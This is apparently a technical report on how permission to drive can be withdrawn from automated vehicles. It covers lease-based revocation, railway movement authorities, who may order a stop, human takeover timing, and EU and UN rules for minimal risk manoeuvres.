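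*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that reduces the gap to about a minute. A revocation authority regularly broadcasts a signed message, called a heartbeat, which contains the time and a short list of certificates to revoke. Each car's security chip sets its clock from the heartbeat, because the chip may not have a trustworthy clock of its own. A chip that finds one of its certificates on the list stops signing messages.

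A dishonest driver could block the heartbeats, but that would stop the chip's clock, so the chip could never sign a message with a time later than the moment of revocation. Other vehicles discard any message whose timestamp is more than a fixed window, T, behind their own clocks. Those clocks may themselves lag by up to T, so revocation takes effect within 2T, or 60 seconds if T is 30 seconds.

Scopelliti and colleagues proved the protocol's guarantees with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. They also simulated 400 vehicles, a tenth of them malicious, on a network that delivered only a fifth of the heartbeats without delay. The median time to revocation was 17 seconds when cars passed every heartbeat to their chips and 32 seconds when attackers blocked every heartbeat that named them. The results support the calculated limit, but they come from computers exchanging messages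 and did not involve stopping a physical vehicle.

| Method | If the car hears nothing | Main cost | Status in road vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop or delete certificates | The permission continues | Repeated sending until the car confirms | Proposed for V2X certificates; European rules let a remote operator ask an ADS to stop |
| Revocation list | The car continues, but others who hold the list can refuse it | Long lists and slow distribution | American design for V2X certificates |
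| Expiry after days or weeks | The permission ends when the supply runs out | A long gap after the decision | European standard for V2X certificates |
| Heartbeat or short lease | The permission ends within a known time | Honest cars lose permission when the link fails | Simulated for V2X certificates; inferred for driving |

### How long withdrawal can take

A lease limits how long revocation can take. The worst case arises when the issuer renews a car's lease, somebody decides to withdraw permission a moment later, and the issuer's order to stop never arrives.

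The lease still has its full length, L, to run. The car's clock may be slow by as much as e, so the car may keep driving until L + e. It then needs a time D to notice the expiry and choose a response, and a time M to carry out the MRM. Adding these together gives

revocation latency ≤ L + e + D + M.

For a lease of 60 seconds, a clock error of one second, a decision time of one second and a manoeuvre of 30 seconds, the limit is

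60 + 1 + 1 + 30 = 92 seconds.

The car drives normally for the first 62 of those seconds. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), it covers about 860 metres before the manoeuvre starts.

| Lease length | Longest revocation latency | Distance at 50 km/h before the manoeuvre starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 42 s | 170 m |
| 60 s | 92 s | 860 m |
| 5 min | 5 min 32 s | 4.2 km |
| 1 h | 1 h 32 s | 50 km |

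The typical delay is somewhat shorter than the limit. If the issuer renews a 60-second lease every 20 seconds, the lease has between 40 and 60 seconds left when a decision is made at a random moment, or 50 on average. With an accurate clock, the average latency would then be 81 seconds.

A stop order that reaches the car works much faster than lease expiry. If the order arrives after one second, the car stops after 1 + 1 + 30 = 32 seconds and travels 28 metres before starting the manoeuvre. An operator should therefore use both, because the order stops most cars quickly and the lease limits how long a car that never receives the order can keep driving.

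A lease also lets the issuer know when permission has ended without any reply from the cars. Gray and Cheriton point out that a server which loses its records in a crash needs a record of only the longest lease it has granted. Once that much time has passed, no earlier lease can still be valid. Similarly, a fleet operator that cannot reach 30 of its cars could tell the regulator that all 30 should be stationary after 92 seconds, though it would not know where they were.

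This holds only under three assumptions. The cars must obey the lease, which tampering or a software fault could prevent. The issuer must stop renewing the lease at the moment of the decision. If a minister signs a notice at noon but the operator's staff enter it at 12.20, the real latency is 20 minutes longer. M must also have an upper limit, which is hard to guarantee where the next safe place to stop may be blocked.

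### The price of a short lease

The best lease would be as short as the network allowed if renewals added no message traffic. On Gray and Cheriton's file server, a 10-second lease cut the traffic for keeping files consistent to a tenth of what checking every access required, and longer leases reduced it little further. This traffic would be small for a fleet of cars. If 1,000 cars each renew every 20 seconds, the server handles 50 requests a second.

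The serious cost for a fleet is needless stops. A car that has lost its link can't tell whether the issuer has withdrawn its permission or the radio has merely failed, and under a lease it has to stop in either case. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles are driving and that each loses its link for longer than L once in 1,000 driving hours. The fleet then makes

1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 needless stop per hour.

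If the fleet drives around the clock, that is 24 a day. A rate that seems negligible for one car can therefore cause daily problems across a fleet, both for the company and for traffic behind the stopped cars.

A longer lease reduces the number of needless stops by an amount that depends on how long outages last. Suppose outages end at random and last 20 seconds on average. The share lasting longer than L seconds is then exp(−L/20), so lengthening the lease from 60 to 120 seconds multiplies the number of needless stops by exp(−3), or about 0.05. The fleet would make one such stop every 20 hours instead of every hour, but the longest revocation latency would rise from 92 to 152 seconds.

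These calculations slightly understate the problem, because an outage can begin just before a renewal is due. With renewals every 20 seconds, a 60-second lease may have only 40 seconds left when the link fails. More frequent renewals would remove most of the difference but would add a little network traffic.

Some real outages have a predictable length. At 50 km/h a car needs 216 seconds to drive through a 3-kilometre tunnel, so if the tunnel has no radio coverage, a 60-second lease will always run out inside it. Gray and Cheriton let the server set a different term for each file and each workstation, with longer terms for distant workstations. A fleet operator could similarly issue a longer lease to a car about to enter a tunnel. This would make revocation slower there, but it would avoid a stop in one of the worst places for it.

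The calculation treats outages as independent, so cars lose their links one at a time. If the lease server failed, every lease in the fleet would end at almost the same moment, which would be far more dangerous than one needless stop an hour.

### Two rules for ending a lease safely

A lease can also control a device that acts on the physical world, where a mistake may be impossible to undo. Tan, Wang and colleagues study such leases for wireless equipment in *A Lease based Hybrid Design Pattern for Proper-Temporal-Embedding of Wireless CPS Interlocking*. They point out that restoring a computer to an earlier state cannot revive a patient who has been killed.

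One example is laser surgery on a patient's windpipe. The patient breathes oxygen from a ventilator, and the laser can set that oxygen on fire. The ventilator therefore has to pause before the laser fires and resume only after the laser has stopped, but if the pause lasts too long, the patient suffocates. Each device may enter its risky state (pausing for the ventilator, firing for the laser) only under a lease with a timer. When the timer runs out, the device leaves that state even if it has received no message.

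Tan and colleagues proved that, with suitable time settings, the devices follow these rules no matter how many messages the network loses. They then tested the design using computers in place of the medical equipment, a volunteer who breathed in time with a display, and a Wi-Fi transmitter that jammed the signals. In two half-hour trials with leases, the laser fired 38 times without breaking a safety rule, and an expiring lease had to switch it off eight times. In two trials without leases, the laser fired 23 times and the system broke the rules seven times.

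The proof assumes that a device is safe once it has left its risky state. A ventilator is safe as soon as it resumes pumping oxygen, but a car has to drive to its safe state, so two further design rules follow.

First, the fallback must work without the permission that the issuer has just withdrawn. A car should be able to pull over without a lease, just as the ventilator can resume pumping without one. One way to achieve this is to divide the authority to drive between a lease, which covers travelling towards a destination, and a permanent authority built into the car, which covers only the MRM. The trip-planning software checks the lease, but the software that steers and brakes during a stop runs without checking it. Like a legal grace period, the permanent authority needs limits, which here apply to time, distance and speed.

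Everything else the manoeuvre uses has to remain available too, including maps, position data and hazard warnings. A link to the control centre may help, but the stop cannot depend on it, since a lost link may be the reason for the stop. In the design for V2X certificates by Scopelliti and colleagues, a revoked chip can no longer sign messages, which is right for a car that spreads false information. But if a fleet used the same credential for driving permission, a car would lose the ability to send trusted warnings just as it slowed down to pull over.

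Second, a car whose permission has a known expiry time should begin to stop early enough to finish by then. Tan and colleagues allow for this by counting the time a device needs to enter and leave its risky state as part of the lease. In the surgical example, the ventilator takes 3 seconds to enter the pause, may stay in it for 35 and takes 6 to leave it, so its lease lasts 44 seconds.

A car with a 60-second lease would subtract 30 seconds for the stopping manoeuvre, one second for the decision and one for clock error. If no renewal has arrived 28 seconds after the lease began, the car begins the manoeuvre and is stationary before the lease runs out. This reduces the longest revocation latency from 92 seconds to 60.

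Starting the stop early means that the car tolerates an outage of only 28 seconds. On the earlier assumption about outages, the fleet would make about five needless stops an hour instead of one. For the car to tolerate 60 seconds again, the issuer would have to grant 92-second leases, which would return the longest latency to 92 seconds. The trade-off between fast revocation and needless stops is therefore no better than before, but starting early ensures that the car still has permission throughout the stop, so the passenger and the operator aren't on an unlawful trip for the last half-minute.

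The time to allow for the manoeuvre depends on the road. If the next safe stopping place is four minutes ahead, the car should not enter that stretch with less than four minutes of permission left. When permission expires hours later, the dispatcher can prevent most problems by not assigning trips that would run past the expiry. If permission ends at midnight, for example, it should not send a car on a 40-minute trip at 11.30 p.m. Planning does not help when an urgent revocation arrives without warning or a stopping place turns out to be full. The car then depends on its separate authority to complete the stop.

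### Movement authorities on the railway

Railways already use permissions that expire and that a control centre can shorten. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), trackside equipment sends a train's onboard computer a movement authority, which sets how far the train may go. EIM's *Control Command and Signalling* (2021) describes how this equipment locates the train by reference to Eurobalises, which are transponders fixed to the track, and sends a description of the track ahead with the movement authority.

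Unlike the car's lease, a movement authority is limited mainly by place. It permits the train to run as far as a point called the end of authority, where the train must stop if no new authority arrives. The glossary in openETCS's *A Subset of Requirements for Benchmarking of Tools* lists two braking curves, one for emergency deceleration and one for intervention. The computer uses such curves to work out where it must apply the brakes if the driver has not, so the train begins to slow well before its authority ends. Starting a car's stop before its lease expires follows the same principle.

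Time limits apply in addition to the distance limit. An authority can cover several sections of track, each with its own timer. According to ERA's *Section timer*, a definition published by the European Union's railway agency, a section becomes unavailable once its timer reaches a set value, and the train's authority shrinks accordingly. This doesn't require a message from the control centre.

ERA's *T_NVCONTACT* defines another timer, which sets the longest time a train may go without a safe message from the Radio Block Centre, the computer that issues authorities by radio, before it reacts. This time corresponds to the lease length L. A European register lists the setting as part of its description of the infrastructure, so it can differ between lines. A road operator could likewise choose different lease lengths for a city centre and a remote valley with poor coverage.

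Abruptly shortening an authority that a train is already using can trigger emergency braking. Europe's Rail's *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by Signaller action* (2026) requires that signallers have commands that avoid forced emergency braking or keep it to a minimum. ETCS allows the control centre to request a shorter authority instead of imposing it. The train's computer checks the proposed stopping point against its braking curves and accepts the request if the train can still stop there normally. Otherwise, it rejects the request and the old authority remains in force. In an emergency, the centre can still order the train to brake immediately.

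A robotaxi operator could send a proposed stopping place with the order to withdraw permission. A car at 100 km/h, which needs 96 metres for an ordinary stop, would refuse a lay-by 60 metres ahead but accept one at 400 metres. Once the car accepted a place, the operator would know where to send help. A refusal may change the stopping place but should not cancel the withdrawal. If the car and the control centre can't agree on a place, the car's time-limited permission still expires.

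Railways have also considered vehicles that are already inside a restricted area, a case that California's Article 3.8 does not settle for suspended permits. Europe's Rail's *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026) describes how a signaller can reduce permission across an area and alert trains. It covers the case of a train inside the area that has not yet slowed to the new speed.

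The comparison with trains fails once the vehicle has stopped. Signalling doesn't give following trains authority to enter the track that a stopped train occupies, so a train can wait on the main line for an hour with little danger from behind. When a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane, the drivers behind it still have permission to proceed, and they must rely on its lights and their own attention to avoid it. V2X warnings could help, but only drivers whose cars can receive them.

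A train also has no choice of path, because it must stop on its rails. A railway can therefore respond to lost radio contact by braking the train, and the rest of the system will protect it. A car that brakes when it loses contact may create the danger that withdrawing permission was supposed to prevent. A road lease needs to leave enough time for the car to reach a place where other traffic won't hit it, or for a person on board to take over.

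## Who can withdraw consent during a trip, and when a human takes over

An expiring lease ends a trip even if nobody can reach the car. Usually someone can intervene before the lease expires. A passenger can press a button, a remote operator can send a message, or a police officer can step into the road and raise a hand. Their aims may conflict, since the passenger wants to get out, the officer may want the street empty, and the operator may need the car to stay exactly where it is.

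### Four grades of command

Commands to end a trip differ mainly in how much further they let the vehicle drive. Vehicle regulations have no common scale for this, but the commands now in use or under discussion fit into four grades.

1. Finish the trip and do not restart: the car takes its passengers to their destination and then stays parked.
2. Leave the area: the car drives out of a closed zone and may continue its trip elsewhere.
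3. Pull over at the next suitable place: the trip ends early, outside the traffic lanes if possible.
4. Stop at once: the car brakes where it is, even in a traffic lane.

The right grade of stop command depends on how soon further driving could hurt somebody. If the operator's insurance lapses at midnight, a car with ten minutes left to drive can finish the trip. If a person may be trapped under the car, even a slow move to the kerb is dangerous and the car must stop at once. Too strong a command is also dangerous, because braking to a halt on a motorway is far more hazardous than the paperwork problem that prompted it.

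If a command doesn't specify a grade, the sensible default is to pull over at the next suitable place, because this ends the trip soon and doesn't leave the car in traffic.

### Passengers

The European Commission requires a stop control that lets passengers request a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) rather than emergency braking. In an MRM, the vehicle slows down and stops in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock by themselves once it is safe, and passengers must have some way out of a stationary vehicle.

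Waymo's robotaxis have a "pull over" control on the passenger screen and in the phone app. After a rider uses it, the car may travel a little further while it looks for a place to stop.

The European rule does not require passengers to prove who they are. That is reasonable for a button inside the car, because a false request causes some delay, while requiring a password could trap someone who was ill or frightened. A person using a phone app may be miles away, so the operator can accept app requests only from the account that booked the current trip.

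If the vehicle's safety concept includes a remote operator, passengers must also be able to call that person over a video link. Cameras must show the operator the cabin and the surroundings, and the operator must be able to open a powered door. The operator can learn from the call that the passenger pressed the stop button by mistake or needs an ambulance. The stop button should still work when the call does not go through.

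### The person in the driving seat

In a Level 3 car, the person in the driving seat can end automated driving by taking control. UN Regulation No. 157 requires protection against accidental deactivation, so that bumping the steering wheel with a knee does not leave the car without a driver. A European dual-mode vehicle has a driver's seat but changes mode only at a standstill, so the person in that seat has to request a stop before taking control.

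In assisted driving, the car can instead withdraw a function from the driver. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers driver control assistance systems (DCAS). These systems steer and control speed, but they are Level 2 systems, not ADSs. The driver must supervise them constantly and remains responsible for the driving.

A DCAS monitors the driver's hands and eyes and warns a driver who stops paying attention. At speeds above 10 km/h, the longest delays that the regulation's original text allows add up as follows.

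| Response by the car | Time since eyes left the road | Time since hands left the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is still watching the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Instruction to take direct control | 13 s | Not specified |
| Start of a safe stop | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

If more than one such stop occurs during a drive, the manufacturer must at least have a strategy to prevent the driver from switching the system on again until the vehicle is next started. Manufacturers may impose a longer lock-out, but under this minimum a driver could park, switch the car off and on, and activate the assistance again.

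The lock-out works without a radio link because the car itself detects the reason for it. It withdraws only the assistance, so the driver can continue by hand. A robotaxi that withdrew its ADS this way would have no driver to take over.

Sensors also limit what such a lock-out can respond to. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly detect mind-wandering. A glance back at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 200 milliseconds, although manufacturers must have a strategy for drivers who keep looking away.

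### Remote operators and Germany's technical supervisor

Under the European rules, a remote operator can change the route or the stopping points and request an MRM. Once the vehicle has stopped, the operator can also confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes. These powers cover most of the four grades. A new route can take the vehicle out of an area, and an MRM request makes it pull over.

The rules also let the operator deactivate the ADS, which would be dangerous while the vehicle is moving. The ADS must keep driving throughout because the operator may not, so a full switch-off makes sense only once the vehicle has stopped.

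Germany's Road Traffic Act allows a "technical supervisor" to deactivate the automated driving function from outside the vehicle, but doesn't require that person to watch each trip continuously. Passengers can deactivate it too. In either case, the vehicle must keep driving itself until it has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

The German supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre when the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule. The car checks the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger people, must reject it and enter a minimal risk condition. This check should prevent a supervisor's mistake from causing the car to hit someone, though the mistake can still delay the car.

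Remote commands need stronger authentication than a button in the cabin, because an attacker could send them from anywhere. The European Commission requires protection against unauthorised access under UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cyber security. Manufacturers must also describe how they prevent unauthorised activation and intervention. German law requires the radio link to be protected and the vehicle to stop itself if the link fails or an intruder accesses it.

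A signed command with a sequence number, like the driving lease described earlier, would let the car reject forged and old messages. It would not help if somebody stole an operator's login. One way to limit that damage is to let one employee stop a single car but require two to stop the whole fleet. The second approval delays a fleet-wide stop by a few seconds, but this is much less harmful than hundreds of cars stopping together on false orders.

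### Police and emergency services

A police officer at the roadside usually has no electronic connection to the car, so European rules require an ADS to detect and respond to officers and emergency vehicles. A British proposal from April 2026 for guidance on the new UN rules, catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, lists instructions such as pulling over, moving out of the way, avoiding a particular road and stopping after a collision. Officers might give these instructions through lights, sirens, loudspeakers or written signs.

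The proposal does not require the ADS to handle every instruction alone. The manufacturer may involve a remote operator or allow the officer to drive, and a car that relies on a person inside as its fallback may hand control to that person. This is useful because a camera-based system may detect a raised hand but be unable to interpret "go round the back of the fire engine and wait by the church".

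An ADS can't easily tell a real officer from an impostor in a yellow jacket. Human drivers have the same difficulty, but a trick that fools one robotaxi may fool every car that runs the same software. The amount of checking should depend on how much harm a false command could do. A car can pull over first and have its remote operator verify the officer afterwards. If someone in uniform waves it past a barrier into a closed road, the operator should check with the police before it moves.

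Officers also need to know whether a person or an ADS is driving. The European Commission requires that they be able to recognise the driving mode of dual-mode vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN task force has presented a first draft of a regulation on lamps that mark automated driving, but that the European Commission and the Netherlands have reservations about the proposed turquoise colour.

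Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law, emergency officials who close an area send the manufacturer an electronic "geofencing" message that marks the area on the map. The manufacturer then has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. The state's 2026 rules also give companies 30 seconds to answer calls from emergency crews.

A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 1 kilometre in two minutes, enough to clear a cordon of a few streets. A car boxed in behind fire engines may not move at all in that time. The message goes to the company rather than to each car, so that the company can confirm the sender once and then use its own secure link to the fleet.

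### The manufacturer

For a private car, the manufacturer may be the only organisation with a permanent data connection. It can withdraw an ADS through a software update or a direct command. European rules require an ADS to support updates under UN Regulation No. 156 and to have an identifiable software version, so a manufacturer can find the cars that run a faulty release.

An update normally waits until the car is parked, so it suits the mildest grade, in which the car finishes the trip and does not restart. For anything more urgent, the manufacturer should request a pullover and disable the ADS only after the car has stopped, because the car needs the ADS to reach the roadside.

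The UN rules on automated driving use the term "remote termination" for the same issue. In December 2025, SAE International and Australia both submitted proposals to clarify the draft on this point, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, a catalogue of working documents.

| Who ends the trip | Channel | How the command can be verified | Usual grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Button in the cabin or phone app | Presence in the car, or the booking account | Pull over |
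| Person in the driving seat | Steering wheel, pedals or switch | Presence in the seat and a deliberate action | None, if that person drives on |
| Remote operator or technical supervisor | Protected radio link | Signed message from an authorised account | Any, but most often pull over |
| Police at the roadside | Gestures, lights, sirens, speech, signs | Appearance, then a check by the remote operator | Pull over, leave the area or stop at once |
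| Emergency officials at a distance | Geofencing message to the company | The company's check of the sender | Leave the area |
| Manufacturer | Update or remote command | Digital signature | Finish the trip and do not restart |

The verification methods in the table are partly design suggestions, since the rules usually require protection without prescribing how to provide it.

### When two commands conflict

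Suppose a passenger presses the stop button on a street that the police are clearing for fire engines. The passenger's right to end the ride doesn't include a right to block the street. The car should accept both commands by cancelling the destination, leaving the closed area and letting the passenger out at the first suitable place beyond it. If the edge of the area is 400 metres away and the car travels at 30 km/h, the passenger waits 48 seconds longer.

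This approach treats ending the trip and choosing where to stop as separate decisions. Any party can withdraw consent, but doing so doesn't give them the right to stop in a dangerous place. European rules support that limit because they forbid an ADS to prioritize the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside.

The delay has to be short, and the passenger has to know about it. A screen showing "Stopping after the police cordon, about 50 seconds" is much less alarming than a car that seems to ignore the button. If the cordon is 3 kilometres deep, or the traffic stops, the remote operator should ask the police whether the passenger can get out sooner.

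A medical emergency can change where the car should stop. If the passenger has stopped breathing, the nearest help may be an ambulance crew inside the cordon, in which case the car should stop beside them. Software that receives only the signals "stop requested" and "area closed" cannot work this out, but a remote operator may be able to, using the cabin camera and video link.

The European rules offer a partial remedy if the car stops in the way after an MRM. A remote operator may ask the ADS to move it to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. Moving 50 metres at that speed takes 30 seconds. The operator must first make sure that nobody is getting out of the car or standing close to it.

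If the operator wants a car to finish its trip but the passenger wants to get out, the car should pull over. If the manufacturer sends a command to finish the trip and an officer then signals a stop, the car obeys the officer, because the manufacturer's command allowed the car to keep driving but did not require it to. A later message from the manufacturer should not release the car from the officer's order.

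### The transition demand

When permission ends in a car with a driver's seat, the person in it may be able to drive manually. The ADS issues a transition demand, which is a timed request to take over. It normally keeps driving while it waits, because the person may need to put down a phone, look around and find the pedals.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, an automated lane-keeping system must ask the driver to take over early enough before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, that the car could still stop itself if the driver didn't respond. If the event is unexpected, the system must ask as soon as it detects the event. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car can normally begin a minimum risk manoeuvre (MRM) ten seconds after the request starts. After a severe failure, it can begin one immediately.

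The system also has to check, before any handover, that the driver could respond. It looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate movement or use of the controls within the last 30 seconds. If it finds too few, it warns the driver, and after 15 more seconds without a response it issues a transition demand. The system therefore tries to hand over control when the driver has fallen asleep, even if the road ahead is clear.

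A known expiry time is a planned event in this sense, although the regulation does not mention permission. Let H be the time allowed for the handover and S the time the car needs to stop if the handover fails. If permission expires at time T, the demand should start no later than

T − (H + S).

If H is the ten-second minimum and S is the 6.9 seconds needed to stop from 100 km/h when braking at 4 m/s², the car must ask about 17 seconds before permission expires. S would be longer if the car had to reach a shoulder.

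An urgent revocation gives no such lead time. The car can still give the person ten seconds to take over, but that wait adds to the revocation latency. If permission was revoked because the ADS might steer into a barrier, waiting for a human could be riskier than starting to slow down immediately. The car can also do both by slowing gently while it waits for the person to take over.

In Great Britain, this interval is the "transition period" under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Once the relevant provisions are in force, a user-in-charge who receives a transition demand will stay protected from prosecution for how the car drives until they take control or the period ends. After that, they will be legally responsible as a driver, even if they have not taken control.

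The Act therefore makes the length of the period matter to the user as well as the engineer. Under the Act, the vehicle is also expected to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, so legal responsibility can pass to a person while the ADS is still stopping the car.

### How quickly people take over

Researchers usually study takeovers in driving simulators, where they can create hazards without endangering anyone. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) compared warnings given five and seven seconds before a hazard in a study of 32 participants. People with the shorter warning decided faster but generally drove worse. Taking the wheel quickly is therefore weak evidence that the driver understands the traffic.

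*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 people took to take control of a simulated automated car when prompted, with no such hazard present. The car travelled at 70 miles per hour, and participants were sometimes reading. They typically took about 4.5 seconds when not reading and 6 seconds when reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

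Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average take-over time across experiments was 2.7 seconds, but the means for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took over faster in urgent situations and when they had practised, and more slowly when they were holding a device.

These results show why an average is a poor basis for a deadline. To allow for the slowest participant, a designer would have to set H at 26 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h would have to give its demand about 33 seconds before permission expired. The results don't show that ten seconds is too short, because Eriksson and Stanton didn't tell participants to hurry and their system did not escalate its warnings as UN Regulation No. 157 requires.

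Simulator studies also underrepresent some real drivers, since participants know that they are in an experiment and few are drunk, ill or three hours into a night drive. The European Commission has proposed guidance for the new UN rules under which user tests should reflect the people likely to use the system and not rely on engineers alone. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the guidance would also encourage manufacturers to explain how they chose the number of participants.

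### Why the car must be able to stop without a driver

A vehicle can hand over control only to someone in the driver's seat who is fit and licensed to drive. A robotaxi may carry a child, a passenger without a licence or nobody. In a private car, the person in the driver's seat may have fainted. The reason for ending the trip can also rule out a handover. For example, if police stop a car because its owner is drunk, the car must not hand control to the owner.

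If a manufacturer revokes permission across a whole fleet, some drivers will fail to take over, even if such failures are rare. Suppose it withdraws permission from 10,000 moving cars and 99 per cent of the drivers take over in time. The other 100 cars must stop themselves, possibly on fast roads and at about the same moment. Better warnings might halve that number, but some cars would still have to stop themselves.

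A person who takes over also needs a vehicle they can drive. If permission is revoked because of faulty brakes or steering, changing the driver does not remove the danger. Handover works best when the fault lies only in the ADS, or when the permission has run out and the person is alert and willing to drive.

### Falling back to assisted driving

A driver who takes over might not have to do everything at once. In December 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed letting an automated driving system fall back to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The car would stop driving itself but would still help the human driver, for example by staying in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

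This could make the first seconds of a takeover easier, because a person who has just looked up from a book could concentrate on the traffic while the car kept a steady course. It also suits cases where an authority has suspended the ADS but not the assistance system. The driver could then lawfully continue with support, provided that the two systems do not share the fault that led to the suspension.

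The danger is that the person may not notice the change, because the steering wheel moves by itself and the car stays in its lane with either system active. With assistance, though, the person has to supervise the car. Under the original timings of UN Regulation No. 171, if the driver looked away, the car could travel unsupervised for up to 18 seconds, or 500 metres at 100 km/h, before it began to stop.

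The existing rules partly protect against this confusion. UNECE requires the display for assisted driving to look clearly different from the one for an ADS. A DCAS that is off may switch on only if the driver deliberately activates it, so an ADS could not switch to it just because the driver had not responded to its demand. A safer sequence would keep the ADS driving until the person had their hands on the wheel, was looking at the road and had confirmed the change.

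The two sets of rules even differ on what counts as "looking at the road". Under UN Regulation No. 171, looking at the dashboard does not count as paying attention. A 2026 proposal for guidance on the ADS rules lists the instrument display, windscreen, mirrors and side windows as areas relevant to driving, though a user may need to have looked at more than one of them. A car that used both systems would need one test strict enough for the moment of transfer.

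Assisted driving is also becoming more capable, which makes the boundary harder for drivers to see. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed wider rules for DCAS. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) criticised them because they would allow risky "Level 2++" technology. Norway accepted that the driver-monitoring provisions had improved but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, was concerned that more hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring assistance too close to an ADS.

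The working group on automated driving has not settled the German and British proposal. In May 2026 it listed "ADS to ADAS transitions" (ADAS means advanced driver assistance systems) and the rules for deactivating an ADS among the existing items that need amendment or improvement. The group has asked for three more years to work through its lists, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

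## What the rules require when the vehicle must stop itself

If nobody on board can take over, the ADS must end the trip with a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). European and United Nations rules set out when it must do so, how hard it may brake and whom it must warn, but give much less detail on where it should stop. None of the vehicle approval rules now in force lists the end of permission as a reason to stop, so a designer has to use some other provision to connect the end of permission to an MRM.

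### Driverless vehicles in the European Union

Annex II to the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 imposes a stricter duty to stop in some situations than in others. When a vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), or a failure prevents the automated driving system (ADS) from driving, the ADS must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). After a collision, it need only "aim" to stop and reach a minimal risk condition (MRC), presumably because the crash may have damaged the brakes, steering or sensors. The ADS must respond safely to a minor fault that doesn't significantly affect it, but need not stop the vehicle. Passengers can also request an MRM.

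The vehicle must come to a full standstill in the "safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. In a tunnel without lay-bys, the safest place within reach may be the traffic lane rather than a shoulder. The Commission sets no limit on how far the vehicle may travel to get there, so a car that stops at the next kerb and one that drives another two kilometres to a car park could both comply. When someone has withdrawn permission, the terms of that permission have to set the limit.

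During the manoeuvre, the ADS must aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder after a severe failure, and if the failure affects the brakes or steering, it must plan the stop around their remaining performance. The 4 m/s² aim still applies after an urgent revocation, because a withdrawn permission is not in itself a failure. The ADS can still brake hard if it has to avoid hitting someone.

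Gentle braking mainly helps the driver behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), and the second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the first car also brakes at 8 m/s², both need the same braking distance, so the second driver must have left a gap at least as long as the distance covered while reacting:

27.8 × 1.5 = 42 metres.

If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², the second slows faster once its driver reacts. After three seconds both cars have lost 12 metres per second, and the gap stops shrinking. Compared with driving on at a steady speed, the first car has by then fallen back ½ × 4 × 3² = 18 metres and the second ½ × 8 × 1.5² = 9 metres. The gap has therefore shrunk by

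18 − 9 = 9 metres.

A driver who takes three seconds to react would need 36 metres even with the gentler braking, which is one reason the warning to other traffic matters. The ADS must signal to passengers and other road users that it intends to stop, for example with hazard lights, in line with local traffic rules. It must report a major failure as soon as it detects one. At the ODD boundary, it must also warn any on-board or remote operator.

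### Automated parking

The European Commission's 2026 amendment adds rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. The system must make a "direct transfer" to a minimal risk condition if it recognises misuse or damage to the car. Misuse could include someone getting into a car whose parking system may operate only when the car is empty. A brief positioning error is not a reason to stop.

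An abrupt stop is less risky in a car park than on a motorway. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 30 km/h stops in about 2 seconds and 9 metres, and the vehicles around it are also moving slowly.

Under the amendment, the parking system stays active until it has completed its switch-off procedure or the car has reached an MRC, so a command to switch off cannot leave a moving car without a driver. In one of the listed approval tests, somebody outside the car overrides or deactivates the system while the car is moving. The car then has to leave an MRC, which implies the command first brought it to one. This is close to a test of withdrawn permission, but the Commission wrote it for commands from a user or attendant, not from an authority that has cancelled a permit.

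### Motorway systems

UN Regulation No. 157 applies to automated lane-keeping systems. The text that MarkLines hosts restricts them to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation's first version also limited their speed to 60 km/h.

If the driver doesn't respond to a transition demand, or a severe failure leaves no time for one, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still end the manoeuvre by taking control.

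Under the first version of the regulation, the car stopped in its own lane. Regulators first allowed these systems for traffic jams, where this was tolerable because the cars behind were also moving slowly. Amendments in 2022 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes, including during an MRM. A car in the fast lane can then change lanes towards the shoulder if it has the necessary sensors and traffic leaves room. A system that cannot change lanes must still stop in its own lane, so two cars approved under the same regulation may stop in very different places.

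### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved two closely related texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both require an automated driving system to bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition" in certain situations.

The two texts enter national law in different ways. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement among countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. If the regulation is not blocked by objections during the period described earlier, it will enter into force on the day of its adoption, according to the United Nations notice. It will not apply in a country that has objected or given notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation on that date.

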